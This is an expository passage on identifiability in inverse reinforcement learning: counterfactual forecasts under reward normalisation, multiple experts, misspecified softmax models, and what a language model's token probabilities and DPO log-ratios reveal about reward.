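The same cancellation happens if we add a known amount to any reward. An entry fee that lowers the reward for entering by 1 reduces entry to 60% under all three rewards. For a fee in dollars, the analyst also needs to know how many units of reward a dollar is worth.

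Rewards that match the same choices can give different predictions when a single reward changes by a percentage. Halving the reward for going in gives an entry rate of 82% under the log-policy reward, 73% under the pleasant-entry reward and 94% under the costly-entry reward. Halving removes part of a pleasure under the pleasant-entry reward and part of a penalty under the other two, and we cannot tell from the choices which is correct.

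The analyst also has to know which limits the expert already faces. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) gives an example with two actions whose rewards are 0 and 2. A safety rule stops the expert from taking the second action more than 75% of the time, and the expert takes it exactly that often. Someone unaware of the rule would infer a reward gap of 1.10 instead of 2 and predict that the expert will keep taking the second action 75% of the time. If the rule were removed, the expert would take it 88% of the time.

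### New discount factors and new dynamics

Now let the discount factor fall to zero. Each action's soft Q is then just its immediate reward, so r₁ and r₂ predict the same policy only if

c(s) − γ E[c(s')]

is the same for every action in a state. Here γ is still the old discount factor, because it determined which rewards matched the record. If γ was positive, the actions must all lead to the same expected c. Unless c happens to satisfy this, the forecasts differ.

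In the two-state example, where the expert in X stays 25% of the time and moves to Y 75% of the time, c is 7.34 in X and 0 in Y for the two anchored rewards. Staying leads back to X and moving leads to Y, so the reward gap between the two actions differs by 0.9 × 7.34 = 6.60. The forecasts for how often the expert moves are far apart:

| Reward | Recorded conditions | Discount factor of zero | Moving fails half the time |
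|---|---|---|---|
| Staying is the anchor | 75% | 99.9% | 85.5% |
| Moving is the anchor | 75% | 67.6% | 74.2% |
| Log-policy reward | 75% | 75% | 75% |

In the last column, the discount factor is still 0.9, but an expert who tries to move ends up back in X half the time. If the reward is a prize for moving, the expert earns it even when the attempt fails and can then earn it again, so moving becomes more attractive. If the reward is a penalty for staying, the expert has no prize to earn again.

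The log-policy reward predicts no change in either case, because its soft value is always zero. Using it to forecast behaviour in a new environment therefore assumes that the expert will keep the old action frequencies.

### What economists found about policy forecasts

Economists call such forecasts counterfactuals, and have worked out which ones stay correct under an arbitrary normalisation. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2014), in *Identification and counterfactuals in dynamic models of market entry and exit*, examined this for firms entering and leaving markets, where analysts most often set the scrap value on exit to zero. In the 2013 working-paper version, they show that forecasts are reliable when the change adds known amounts to entry costs, operating costs or scrap values, but not when it alters how the price of land evolves.

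Potential shaping shows why. Let k(z) be the scrap value when market conditions are z. Setting it to zero, without changing the firm's choices, changes the estimated fixed cost to

true fixed cost + k(z) − γ E[k(z')]

For example, suppose a firm's land would sell for 100 now or next year, and γ is 0.9. The estimated fixed cost is 10 too high because it includes the cost of waiting a year to sell. If a reform makes the firm expect a price of 110 next year, the cost of waiting falls to 1. A forecast that keeps the estimated fixed cost unchanged misses this extra reason to stay open. In Aguirregabiria and Suzuki's numerical examples, errors of this kind can reverse the sign of a predicted effect.

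*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a matching reward to predict behaviour correctly under a much wider range of changes. The prediction remains correct when an action is removed, but if this also removes states, the remaining next-state probabilities must meet further conditions. It is generally not reliable when one group is given the preferences of another, because the two estimated rewards may be shaped differently. In the paper's entry model, the predicted turnover under a percentage subsidy for entry costs is too high if the analyst has set fixed costs to zero. Profits then look too high, so the estimated entry costs and scrap values must also be too high to fit the observed choices. As a result, firms in the model can profit by repeatedly entering with the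 subsidy and leaving.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also tested the issue on American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier model by Paul Scott had set some of the costs of switching land use to zero. They used land resale prices to measure the owners' long-run values, and rejected those zeros. The old and new models still predicted the same response to a lasting change in crop returns. But they predicted responses in opposite directions to an increase in replanting costs resembling the effect of a fertiliser tax.

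Restricting the form of the reward can make more forecasts reliable, but only if the restrictions are correct. Kalouptsidi and colleagues examined published forecasts of what would happen if market volatility or long-run averages changed. Most of these forecasts are identified only under the studies' parametric assumptions.

Matching rewards can agree about behaviour in new conditions but disagree about welfare. Suppose we double every reward in the one-step 50/30/20 example. Any matching reward predicts that the expert will take A 66% of the time, B 24% and C 11%. But the expert's soft value rises by 0.64 if the original rewards were 0.92, 0.41 and 0, and falls by 0.97 if we use the log-policy reward. The changes differ because doubling the rewards also doubles any constant the analyst included in them.

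### Why choices do not reveal the discount factor

All of this assumes that the analyst knows the expert's discount factor. The analyst cannot infer it from behaviour in one unchanging environment, because Cao and colleagues show how to construct a matching reward for any discount factor. In the two-state example with staying as the anchor, the reward for moving must be 1.10 if the discount factor is 0, 1.79 if it is 0.5 and 7.34 if it is 0.9. All three combinations produce the same choices.

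A wrong discount factor γ can also cause errors in forecasts that would otherwise be safe. When buying becomes impossible in the shop, all matching rewards predict the same entry rate for a given γ, but that rate is 68% if the analyst chooses a γ of 0.9, 74% if 0.5 and 80% if zero.

Most studies therefore take γ as given. Kalouptsidi and colleagues cite 2020 work by Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord on the conditions needed to identify it. One possible condition is that some rewards are equal. Suppose that two doors have the same immediate reward. The first leads to a room where the soft value is 1. The second leads to the same room through a corridor with no reward and no choice. In the room, the expert can end the process for a reward of zero, and does so 37% of the time. We can calculate the soft value of 1 from that percentage without using γ.

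The first door is worth γ in future value and the second is worth γ², so the log-odds between them are

γ − γ²

If the expert chooses the first door 55.2% of the time, the log-odds are 0.21. Assuming equal rewards, only discount factors of 0.3 and 0.7 fit this. Both give a weak preference for the first door, because an impatient expert hardly cares about the room and a patient one hardly minds the corridor. A third door with a longer corridor would distinguish between the two discount factors.

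### Observing the same reward in a second environment

If the discount factors are known, a second expert with the same reward can often settle what one expert's choices leave open. The second expert can also be the same person in another environment. Let v₁ and v₂ be the two experts' soft values. Each expert's choices give a formula for the shared reward, and setting the formulas equal gives, for every state and action,

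v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s')] − v₂(s) + γ₂ E₂[v₂(s')] = log π₂(a|s) − log π₁(a|s)

where E₁ and E₂ use each expert's own next-state probabilities. The rank condition introduced earlier requires the coefficients of the 2n soft values to form a matrix of rank 2n − 1.

For a case that passes, take the two-state expert with a discount factor of 0.9 and add one with a discount factor of zero. The coefficients are:

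| Equation | v₁(X) | v₁(Y) | v₂(X) | v₂(Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in X | 0.1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Moving from X | 1 | −0.9 | −1 | 0 |
| Either action in Y | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −1 |

These three rows are independent, so the rank is 3, as required for two states. Suppose the second expert moves 90% of the time. Then the reward for moving must exceed the reward for staying by log 9 = 2.20. If we set the rewards in Y to zero, the rewards are −0.57 for staying and 1.63 for moving, so neither anchor was right.

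The extra equations can also refute the assumption of a shared reward. Both actions in Y lead back to Y, and the first expert chooses evenly between them. If the second expert preferred one of them, no single reward could fit both experts.

In a case that fails, the two states are wet and dry days, and the commuter chooses between two routes. Tomorrow's weather doesn't depend on the route, so both routes have the same next-state probabilities, and the rows for the second route repeat those for the first. The rank is 2 instead of 3. Adding 5 to the reward of both routes on wet days changes nobody's choices. More experts would not help, even if the weather followed a different pattern for each of them. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves the general result for any part of the state that evolves independently of the actions and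 the rest of the state. Stock prices and customer demand are often modelled this way, so the problem is common in economics and finance.

When only the discount factor differs, a simpler test is to subtract each other action's matrix of next-state probabilities from the first action's and stack the differences. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank n − 1, which is also the condition for identifying a state-only reward from one expert. In the earlier three-room example, one action always leads to room 2 and the other leads to room 1 or room 3 with equal probability. The rank there is 1 rather than 2, so a second discount factor would not help either.

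Failing the test doesn't make every forecast wrong. The commuter's unknown bonus for wet days doesn't affect their behaviour in any city where they can't control the weather, but it would if they could move to a drier city. In general, the remaining ambiguity doesn't affect predictions in a new environment if it amounts to potential shaping there too.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that exact forecasts in every environment close to the original and under every safety limit require recovering the reward up to a constant. With one expert and no restriction on the reward, that recovery is impossible when there is more than one state.

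### When the environments are only slightly different

The rank test gives a yes or no answer, which can be misleading with finite data. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with a discount factor of 0.9 and two states, a bad one with reward 0 and a good one with reward 1. In the first environment, both actions lead to the bad state 75% of the time. In the second, they lead there 25% of the time, except that one action, when taken in the bad state, leads there slightly more often, say 26% of the time.

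This tiny difference is enough to pass the rank test. But a reward with the wrong sign, −1 in the good state, fits the first expert perfectly because that expert's actions have no effect. In the second environment, the expert avoids the slightly worse action 50.2% of the time under the true reward and 49.8% under the reversed one. That gap would reach two standard errors only after about 50,000 choices in the bad state.

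The mistake becomes obvious in a third environment, where the bad state always leads to the good one and an expert in the good state can choose whether to stay. The true reward predicts that the expert will stay 66% of the time, while the reversed reward predicts 36%.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank test with angles. In each environment, the reward changes that don't affect choices form a subspace, like a line or plane but possibly with more dimensions. Any two of these subspaces share the constant rewards, so the smallest angle between them is zero. The second-smallest angle, θ₂, measures how close they are to sharing another direction. It is positive exactly when the rank test passes, and it is very small in the example.

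Suppose that both experts fall short of the best possible reward plus entropy by at most ε under the recovered reward. Then a policy trained on the recovered reward in any new environment falls short, under the true reward, by at most a constant times

ε / sin²(θ₂/2)

When the angle is small, halving it roughly quadruples this bound. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, rewards of size up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the constant in the bound includes a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. The theorem is therefore more useful for choosing between pairs of environments than for deciding how much data to collect.

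In gridworld experiments, one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. When stronger winds made the two environments more different, the recovered rewards worked better both in a south wind and in still air with the controls rearranged.

With only one expert, similarity between the old and new environments helps instead. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the error using the largest angle between the two subspaces, which is small when the next-state probabilities are nearly the same in both environments. This bound is consistent with their result about exact forecasts because it allows some error, part of which can remain however long the record is.

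### Choosing where to watch the expert

If demonstrations are hard to collect but environments are easy to rearrange, the analyst can choose where to observe the expert. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes cycling through the available environments to get a rough reward estimate, then repeatedly picking the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The paper assumes a reward that is linear in known features and an expert with a known temperature.

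The error in a new environment provably has two parts. One shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect choices in any of the available environments, so more demonstrations from those environments can't reduce it.

The simulations used environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments and was then tested in 1,000 new environments. The environments in the first set all differed from one another to a similar degree, while some in the second set were much more alike than others. The table gives the largest shortfall in reward plus entropy.

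| Method | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most informative environment from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Cycling first, then choosing | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Cycling throughout | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Inferring a reward from one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Behaviour cloning from one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

An inferred reward transferred better than a copied policy only when the demonstrations came from several environments. With one environment, it gave worse results than copying the expert's action frequencies, although better transfer is the usual argument for inferring a reward. Choosing environments carefully mattered most in the uneven set, where cycling wasted demonstrations on environments that gave much the same information. Skipping the initial cycle worked best, although the theoretical guarantee requires that cycle.

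In a second test with 100 random mazes, choosing mazes from the start needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling through them with 100. The mazes chosen were often ones in which walls blocked every goal. In an open maze of this kind, the expert wanders evenly, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally rewarding.

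## What if the expert does not follow the softmax rule?

The forecasts so far assumed that the expert chooses by the softmax rule, and a perfect fit does not support that assumption. Suppose a commuter picks a route each morning by drawing a ball from a bag that holds five balls for route A, three for B and two for C. Under the softmax rule, rewards of 0.92, 0.41 and 0 reproduce the commuter's choices exactly, and adding 1 to C's reward would double its share to about 40%. But the commuter would keep drawing from the same bag, so no reward for taking C would change its share.

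Any policy that gives every action positive probability can mislead an analyst in this way, because using the log of the policy as the reward reproduces the policy. So if the reward can be any function of state and action, choice frequencies from one unchanging environment cannot contradict the softmax model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that the fitted reward is still well defined in such cases, but need not be the expert's own.

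### Mixed groups

Suppose half of a group of experts choose A over B 90% of the time and the other half choose A 10% of the time. The reward gap between A and B is log 9 ≈ 2.20 for the first half and −2.20 for the second. If the analyst pools the records, A's share is 50% and the fitted gap is zero, which is wrong for every expert in the group.

The pooled fit also wrongly forecasts the effect of a known bonus, even though all matching rewards agree on that forecast. If A's reward rises by 1, the pooled model predicts that A's share will rise from 50% to 73%. In fact, A's share rises to 96% in one half and 23% in the other, an average of 60%. The rise is smaller because most of these people have strong preferences, so a bonus of 1 changes few of their choices.

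The analyst can detect the problem if the records show who made each choice. If everyone in this group chooses on two separate days, 82% will make the same choice both times, compared with 50% if everyone were really indifferent. The analyst can then fit each person separately, or make the person's type part of the state.

### Mistakes that look like preferences

In the earlier example, a safe action pays 0 and a risky one pays 4 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise, so the risky action loses 0.5 on average. If an expert with a weight of 1 on payoff wrongly believes that the chance of winning is 0.3, the risky action seems to gain 0.5 on average, and the expert takes it 62% of the time. An analyst who uses the true odds must explain log-odds of 0.5 with an expected payoff of −0.5, which requires a weight of −1. This weight fits the choices perfectly but implies that the expert dislikes winning.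 If the analyst asked the expert about the odds and used the answer, the weight would be +1.

Some mistakes have nothing to do with beliefs about the outcome. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods such as chocolate. If the state includes those digits, the softmax model will fit the purchases with a reward function in which people with high digits like chocolate more.

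An expert may also be unaware of an option. If a commuter has never noticed route C, its frequency is zero, and the fitted reward for C is very low. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues showing that wrong assumptions about the available options can be catastrophic in some cases. It also cites an experimental study in which Lawrence Chan and colleagues found that the wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that better models reduce them.

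### Similar options break the fixed odds

Under the softmax rule, the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their values, so adding or removing a third action in the same state does not change those odds. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Together with the requirement that better actions have higher probabilities, this property implies the softmax rule. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives the argument, which goes back to work by Duncan Luce in 1959. Let ψ(d) be the odds between two actions whose values differ by d. The odds of A against C must equal the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C, so

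ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, which give the softmax rule at some temperature. The argument requires at least three actions, because with only two, many other increasing functions satisfy the condition.

People often violate the property when options are similar. Suppose a commuter takes a car half the time and a red bus half the time, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The softmax rule predicts that the commuter will now take each vehicle a third of the time. A commuter who doesn't care about colour will more plausibly keep driving half the time and split the rest evenly between the buses, which changes the odds of the car against the red bus from 1:1 to 2:1.

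An analyst who sees only the new choices would infer that the car's reward is 0.69 higher than either bus's, although the commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a bus. If the company then withdraws the blue bus, the fitted model predicts that the commuter will drive 67% of the time, whichever matching reward the analyst uses. The commuter will actually drive 50% of the time.

The error also affects earlier decisions. Removing an action with probability π lowers the soft value by −log(1 − π), so in the softmax model the second colour of bus raises the commuter's soft value by 0.41. A softmax commuter would give up some reward to reach a stop served by both colours. Pitis derives this bonus from a further assumption, which Pitis calls strong, that an action's probability depends only on how much value the expert would lose without it. Pitis proposes these conditions as rules for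 designing agents, not as a description of people, and considers fixed odds compelling only when the actions are independent.

### Other kinds of randomness

The softmax rule comes from adding entropy to the expected reward. In their 2023 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare it with a rule that comes from subtracting half the sum of the squared action probabilities instead. Both rules penalise concentrated choices, but they can lead to very different inferences.

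With rewards of 0 and 2, an expert who follows the entropy rule takes the better action 88% of the time. Under the squared penalty, the expert takes it every time, as they would for any reward gap of at least 1. The record then gives only a lower limit on the gap, even with unlimited data and a known penalty. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, without safety limits, the only ambiguity is again potential shaping if the slope of the penalty becomes infinite as any action's probability approaches zero, which is true of entropy but not of the squared penalty.

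The two rules also disagree when every action has positive probability. For the 50/30/20 expert, the squared penalty implies rewards of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, plus any constant. A's advantage over C is then 3 times B's, compared with 2.26 times under the softmax rule. Changing the temperature would not remove this difference, because it scales both advantages equally.

A simpler kind of randomness hides some preferences completely. Suppose an expert choosing among routes A, B and C takes the best one 70% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among all three. If A is best, the expert takes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. The softmax fit gives B and C the same reward, however much the expert prefers one to the other.

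### Can simplicity separate values from mistakes?

These examples suggest inferring both the reward and how the expert chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this cannot be done from behaviour alone, even with a preference for simple explanations.

They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward and p is a planner that turns any reward into a policy. A pair explains the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem states that for every reward and every policy, some planner maps the reward to the policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return π.

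All of these pairs explain the 50/30/20 split:

| Rewards for A, B and C | Planner |
|---|---|
| 0.92, 0.41, 0 | Softmax |
| −0.92, −0.41, 0 | Softmax with the sign of the reward reversed, so that worse actions are more likely |
| 0, 0, 0 | Draw a ball from the bag, whatever the reward |

Observing the expert in more environments may not help. The planners in the top two rows, each paired with its own reward, predict the same behaviour however the options or dynamics change. But a helper who tried to maximise the reward in the second row would always choose C.

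When many explanations fit, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Each explanation pairs a planner with a reward, and running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. They construct pairs that come close to this minimum. One combines a zero reward with a planner that always returns the observed policy. Another combines a reward for doing whatever the person does with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The log-policy reward with a softmax planner is the softmax version of that second pair.

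The remaining step is the conjecture that a pair we would consider reasonable is more complex than these. A pair in which some behaviour is a mistake must specify what the person should have done, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the policy does not contain this information. For example, the pair would have to specify how much the social security digits distorted the price of chocolate and how much they distorted the price of wine. Human judgement doesn't provide one clear standard either. People disagree about which choices are rational in well-known puzzles, and the order of survey questions affects what they say about their own values.

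This last step is the weakest. A reasonable pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce the policy. If people act on wants through flawed planning, describing the wants and the flaws may take less space than listing the behaviour. The artificial pairs would then have no advantage, since they also need a description of the policy. The argument may also prove too much. We could explain the history of the universe with an empty starting point and a law stating that everything happens as it did, but physicists do not conclude from this that simplicity is useless for finding laws.

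Neither objection rules out the reversed pair. Reversing two signs adds almost nothing to a program's length, and which version is shorter could depend on the programming language. The choice between them does not affect predictions, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to give the person what they value. The argument therefore leaves open whether simplicity favours the artificial pairs, but it shows that neither behaviour nor simplicity can reliably determine the sign of the reward.

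Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that analysts need "normative assumptions", which are assumptions from outside the observations about what people value or what counts as a mistake. The softmax rule is one, since it assumes that people usually do what is better for them. Weaker assumptions are possible. Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as a tendency to overvalue the near future. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data, in a separate step from learning the reward, but Skalse and Abate report that this approach had significant practical difficulties.

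### Which errors leave the reward usable

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this exactly. Let f be the rule that the analyst assumes for turning rewards into policies, and g the rule that the expert follows. With unlimited data, the analyst finds a reward r̂ for which f(r̂) = g(r), where r is the true reward. The assumed rule f is robust to g if every such r̂ is equivalent to r. (The definition also requires that f recover an equivalent reward when it is correct, and that f be able to produce every policy that g does.)

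Skalse and Abate use two standards for when two rewards are equivalent. Under the strict standard, the rewards must rank all policies in the same order by expected reward. Under the looser one, they need only have the same best policies.

By the strict standard, the softmax model is robust only to a wrong temperature. Two rewards that depend on the state and action rank all policies identically only if they differ by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, or both. Potential shaping does not affect choices, and multiplying the reward by a positive number has the same effect as changing the temperature.

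The temperature must still be the same in every state. Suppose the right route is worth 1 more than the wrong one on dry days, when the expert's temperature is 1. On wet days it is worth 1.5 more, but the expert is distracted and has a temperature of 2. The log-odds of taking the right route are then 1 on dry days and 0.75 on wet days, so an analyst who assumes a single temperature will wrongly conclude that choosing well matters more on dry days. If wet and dry days are equally common, the fitted reward ranks the policy "right only on dry days" above "right only on wet days", although it still identifies the best policy.

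A related model meets the looser standard for a wider range of experts. It applies the softmax formula to ordinary Q-values, which assume the best action at every later step. Skalse and Abate call this model Boltzmann rationality, and call the softmax policy used here maximal causal entropy. The Boltzmann model identifies the correct optimal policies for any expert who gives every action positive probability and takes the best actions most often.

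The softmax model offers no such guarantee, because it adds value for later choices. In the earlier example, a driver reaches a fork where one road leads straight to the destination and the other splits in two. If the direct route is worth 0.3 less than each of the other two and the driver follows the Boltzmann model, the driver takes the direct road 43% of the time. The softmax model adds log 2 = 0.69 to the value of the other road for its later choice, so fitting it to the 43% makes the direct route seem 0.39 better than the others, when it is 0.3 worse.

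Neither model is robust to wrong next-state probabilities, or to a wrong discount factor when actions affect the next state. Skalse and Abate (2024) replace the yes-or-no standards with a distance between rewards, which is 0 when the rewards rank policies identically and 1 when they are opposites. The distance is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, however small the error in the discount factor.

The theorem sounds worse than the typical case because it covers all possible rewards, including those with very large payoffs that nearly cancel. At a discount factor of 0.9, for example, an entry fee of 900 cancels a payoff of 1,000 one step later. If we mistakenly use 0.901, the two add up to 1, enough to outweigh a real preference of 0.5 for staying out. With a fee of 0.9 and a payoff of 1, the same error changes the total by only 0.001.

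Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the policy itself can reverse the inferred reward. For example, an expert who takes the first of two actions 50.25% of the time has a reward gap of +0.01, and one who takes it 49.75% of the time has a gap of −0.01. They acknowledge that the proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which an analyst could exclude by assuming that the expert's preferences have some minimum size.

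### Tests that can reject the model

An unrestricted reward can fit any policy in one environment, so we can test whether the expert follows the softmax rule only by restricting the class of rewards or by observing the expert under more than one set of conditions.

In the route example, where the reward depends only on minutes saved, the step from C to B is worth as much as the step from B to A. Under the softmax rule, the odds of A against B must therefore equal the odds of B against C. A likelihood-ratio test compares the fitted policy with the observed frequencies by doubling the difference in their log-likelihoods. If 100 choices split 60/10/30 among A, B and C, the statistic is 26.4, far above the usual 5% threshold of 3.84, so the test rejects the model. A 50/30/20 split gives 0.05, so the test does not reject it.

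A rejection does not show which assumption failed. The 60/10/30 expert may not follow the softmax rule, or may follow it and dislike something about route B that the features do not capture. Adding a feature for B makes the model fit, as before, but the data can then no longer test the softmax rule.

The same kind of check is easier to interpret with held-out moments, which are averages that the analyst did not use for fitting. The model fitted to minutes saved predicts that the 60/10/30 expert will take B 31 times in 100, but the expert took it 10 times in 100. Held-out choices from the same states cannot test an unrestricted fit, because with enough data their frequencies match those the model already reproduces.

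Changing the available options tests the softmax rule even when the reward is unrestricted. If A closes, the expert who takes the best route 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random will take the better of B and C 85% of the time, while the softmax model predicts 50%. Some other choice rules are hard to distinguish from softmax. If C closes for the 50/30/20 expert, A's share should rise to 62.5% under the softmax rule and 60% under the squared penalty. That difference reaches two standard errors only after about 1,500 choices.

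The commuter with the bag would pass this test. Without the balls for C, A's share is five in eight, the 62.5% that the softmax rule predicts. Changes to later options may not reveal a habit either. If the shop no longer sells anything, a visitor who enters out of habit will enter as often as before, but so will a softmax expert with a discount factor of zero.

When people compare only two options at a time, the analyst can test whether the log-odds are additive. If someone prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each log-odds is 1. The log-odds for A over C should then be 2, which means they should prefer A to C 88% of the time. This prediction assumes the same temperature for every comparison. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that methods for learning from human feedback typically treat the temperature as a fixed measure of how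 noisy the feedback is.

Observing the same expert in several environments provides more checks. With n states and k actions, two environments give 2n(k − 1) independent frequencies. Adding a constant to the reward does not change the policy, so a reward shared by both environments can account for at most nk − 1 of these frequencies. This leaves at least n(k − 2) + 1 conditions that the frequencies must satisfy, or 61 for 20 states and five actions. If they violate these conditions, the expert may not follow the softmax rule, or their reward, temperature or beliefs may have changed between environments.

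Other models of choice have their own tests. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers agents who choose how much costly information to gather before acting, so some of their apparent mistakes come from saving effort. A set of linear inequalities has a solution exactly when some utility and information cost explain all the agent's choices across several environments. The solutions give a range of possible utilities rather than a single one.

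## What do a language model's token probabilities reveal about reward?

A language model follows the softmax rule by construction, though people may not. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every possible token, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. Researchers have therefore tried to treat the logits as soft Q-values and extract a reward from them. But as with the commuter who draws balls from a bag, a perfect softmax fit does not show that the model pursues a reward, or that the people who wrote its training text did.

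### From token probabilities to the reward of a response

In this decision process, the state is the prompt x plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. Choosing a token adds it to the text, so transitions are deterministic. We assume that the language model is softmax-optimal with temperature 1, that there is no discounting, and that the value after the last token is zero. We can set γ to 1 because a length limit keeps returns finite.

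Let s' be the text after the writer adds token a to text s. The softmax rule and the soft Bellman equation then give

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s)

When we add these up over a whole response y, the value of each partial text appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the prompt's value is left:

log π(y|x) = R(x,y) − V(x)

R(x,y) is the total reward of the response, and π(y|x) is the product of its token probabilities. V(x) is the log of the sum of exp R(x,y) over every possible response, so a whole response behaves like one action in a one-step choice.

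Suppose two responses to the same prompt have log-probabilities of −12 and −15. Their total rewards are V(x) − 12 and V(x) − 15, so the first is worth 3 more, whatever V(x) is. If the temperature is unknown, the gap is 3 times the temperature. If the conversation continues, the gap also includes any difference in the value of what follows each response.

We cannot compare responses to different prompts in this way. A response to another prompt with a log-probability of −5 is not necessarily better than the one at −12, because adding 100 to the reward of every response to one prompt raises V(x) by 100 and leaves their probabilities unchanged. A short factual question has few sensible answers, so each can be quite likely, while a request for a poem has so many that even an excellent one is very unlikely.

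Token probabilities also don't determine how much of the reward to credit to each token. Suppose the response with log-probability −12 has three tokens, with log-probabilities of −2, −9 and −1. The log-policy reward gives the tokens these amounts. Another reward gives 0 to the first two and −12 to the last, and potential shaping turns one reward into the other. Each partial text can have its own potential, so we can divide the −12 among the three tokens however we like. The −9 shows that the second token was unlikely given the text before it, but not that it accounts for most of the low reward.

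A language model's token probabilities don't determine the reward for each token. Adding 5 to every logit at one point in the text leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it moves 5 units of reward from the previous token to the current one. *LC-ERD* (2026) concludes that logits are inherently soft Q-functions because both maximise the same likelihood, but many sets of logits maximise it. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) makes the more careful claim that a language model's logits are always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward, and that they contain a free constant at each step.

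### Why direct preference optimisation can ignore the prompt constant

Developers often train a model to earn a reward while staying close to a reference model, which is usually the model they started from. The penalty for moving away is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference. This is the same as adding β log π_ref(a|s) to the reward for each token and giving an entropy bonus of weight β. The same sum over tokens then gives

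β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = R(x,y) − V(x)

where V(x) is now β log Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β). Computing this constant would require a sum over every possible response.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, avoids the sum by using comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual model of this choice, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, is a softmax over the two rewards:

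P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(x,y₂) − R(x,y₁)))

Only the difference between the rewards matters, and V(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) substitutes the log-ratios for the rewards and fits the policy directly by maximizing the likelihood of the annotators' choices, without a separate reward model. The original derivation treats a whole response as a single action, but Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 paper shows that it also works token by token.

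For example, suppose β is 0.1 and the trained model gives the two responses log-probabilities of −12 and −15, while the reference gives them −20 and −13. The log-ratios are 8 and −2, so the first response's reward is higher by 0.1 × 10 = 1, and an annotator should prefer it 73% of the time. If the reference had given −10 and −18 instead, the log-ratios would be −2 and 3, and the second response would have the higher reward even though the trained model is less likely to write it. The inferred reward depends on both the reference and the trained model.

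The missing constant also matters when interpreting DPO training, where the log-ratio often falls even for the responses that annotators preferred. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the average of β times the log-ratio over the reference model's own responses is −β times a divergence, so it is zero when training starts and negative once the two models differ. If the reference model learned from the preferred responses, the average log-ratio over those responses must therefore fall too. Without V(x), this fall doesn't show that their reward has decreased. The gap between preferred and rejected responses is still meaningful, and it grew in their experiment.

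They also coloured each token of a summary by its log-ratio. When they changed a salary offer from 38k to 250k and an entry-level job to a management position, the altered words stood out. This is useful for finding errors, but it is a single example, and the log-ratio is only one of many ways to divide the total among the tokens.

### Training on rewards extracted from demonstrations

DPO needs comparisons, but much of a model's training uses only demonstrations, which are examples of good responses. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict each next token of a demonstration, which is behaviour cloning. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) extended this objective and extracted rewards from the resulting models. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes learning a reward and a policy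 together as supervised fine-tuning with the extra constraint that the policy be optimal for some reward. If optimality includes the entropy bonus, every policy is optimal for its log-policy reward, so the constraint matters only when something restricts the reward.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of IQ-Learn, the method that fits Q directly, when there is no discounting and no extra penalty on the reward. They then used the fine-tuned model to train itself further. Their reward for each token is

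log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_half(a|s)

where π_SFT is the fine-tuned model and π_half is a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning.

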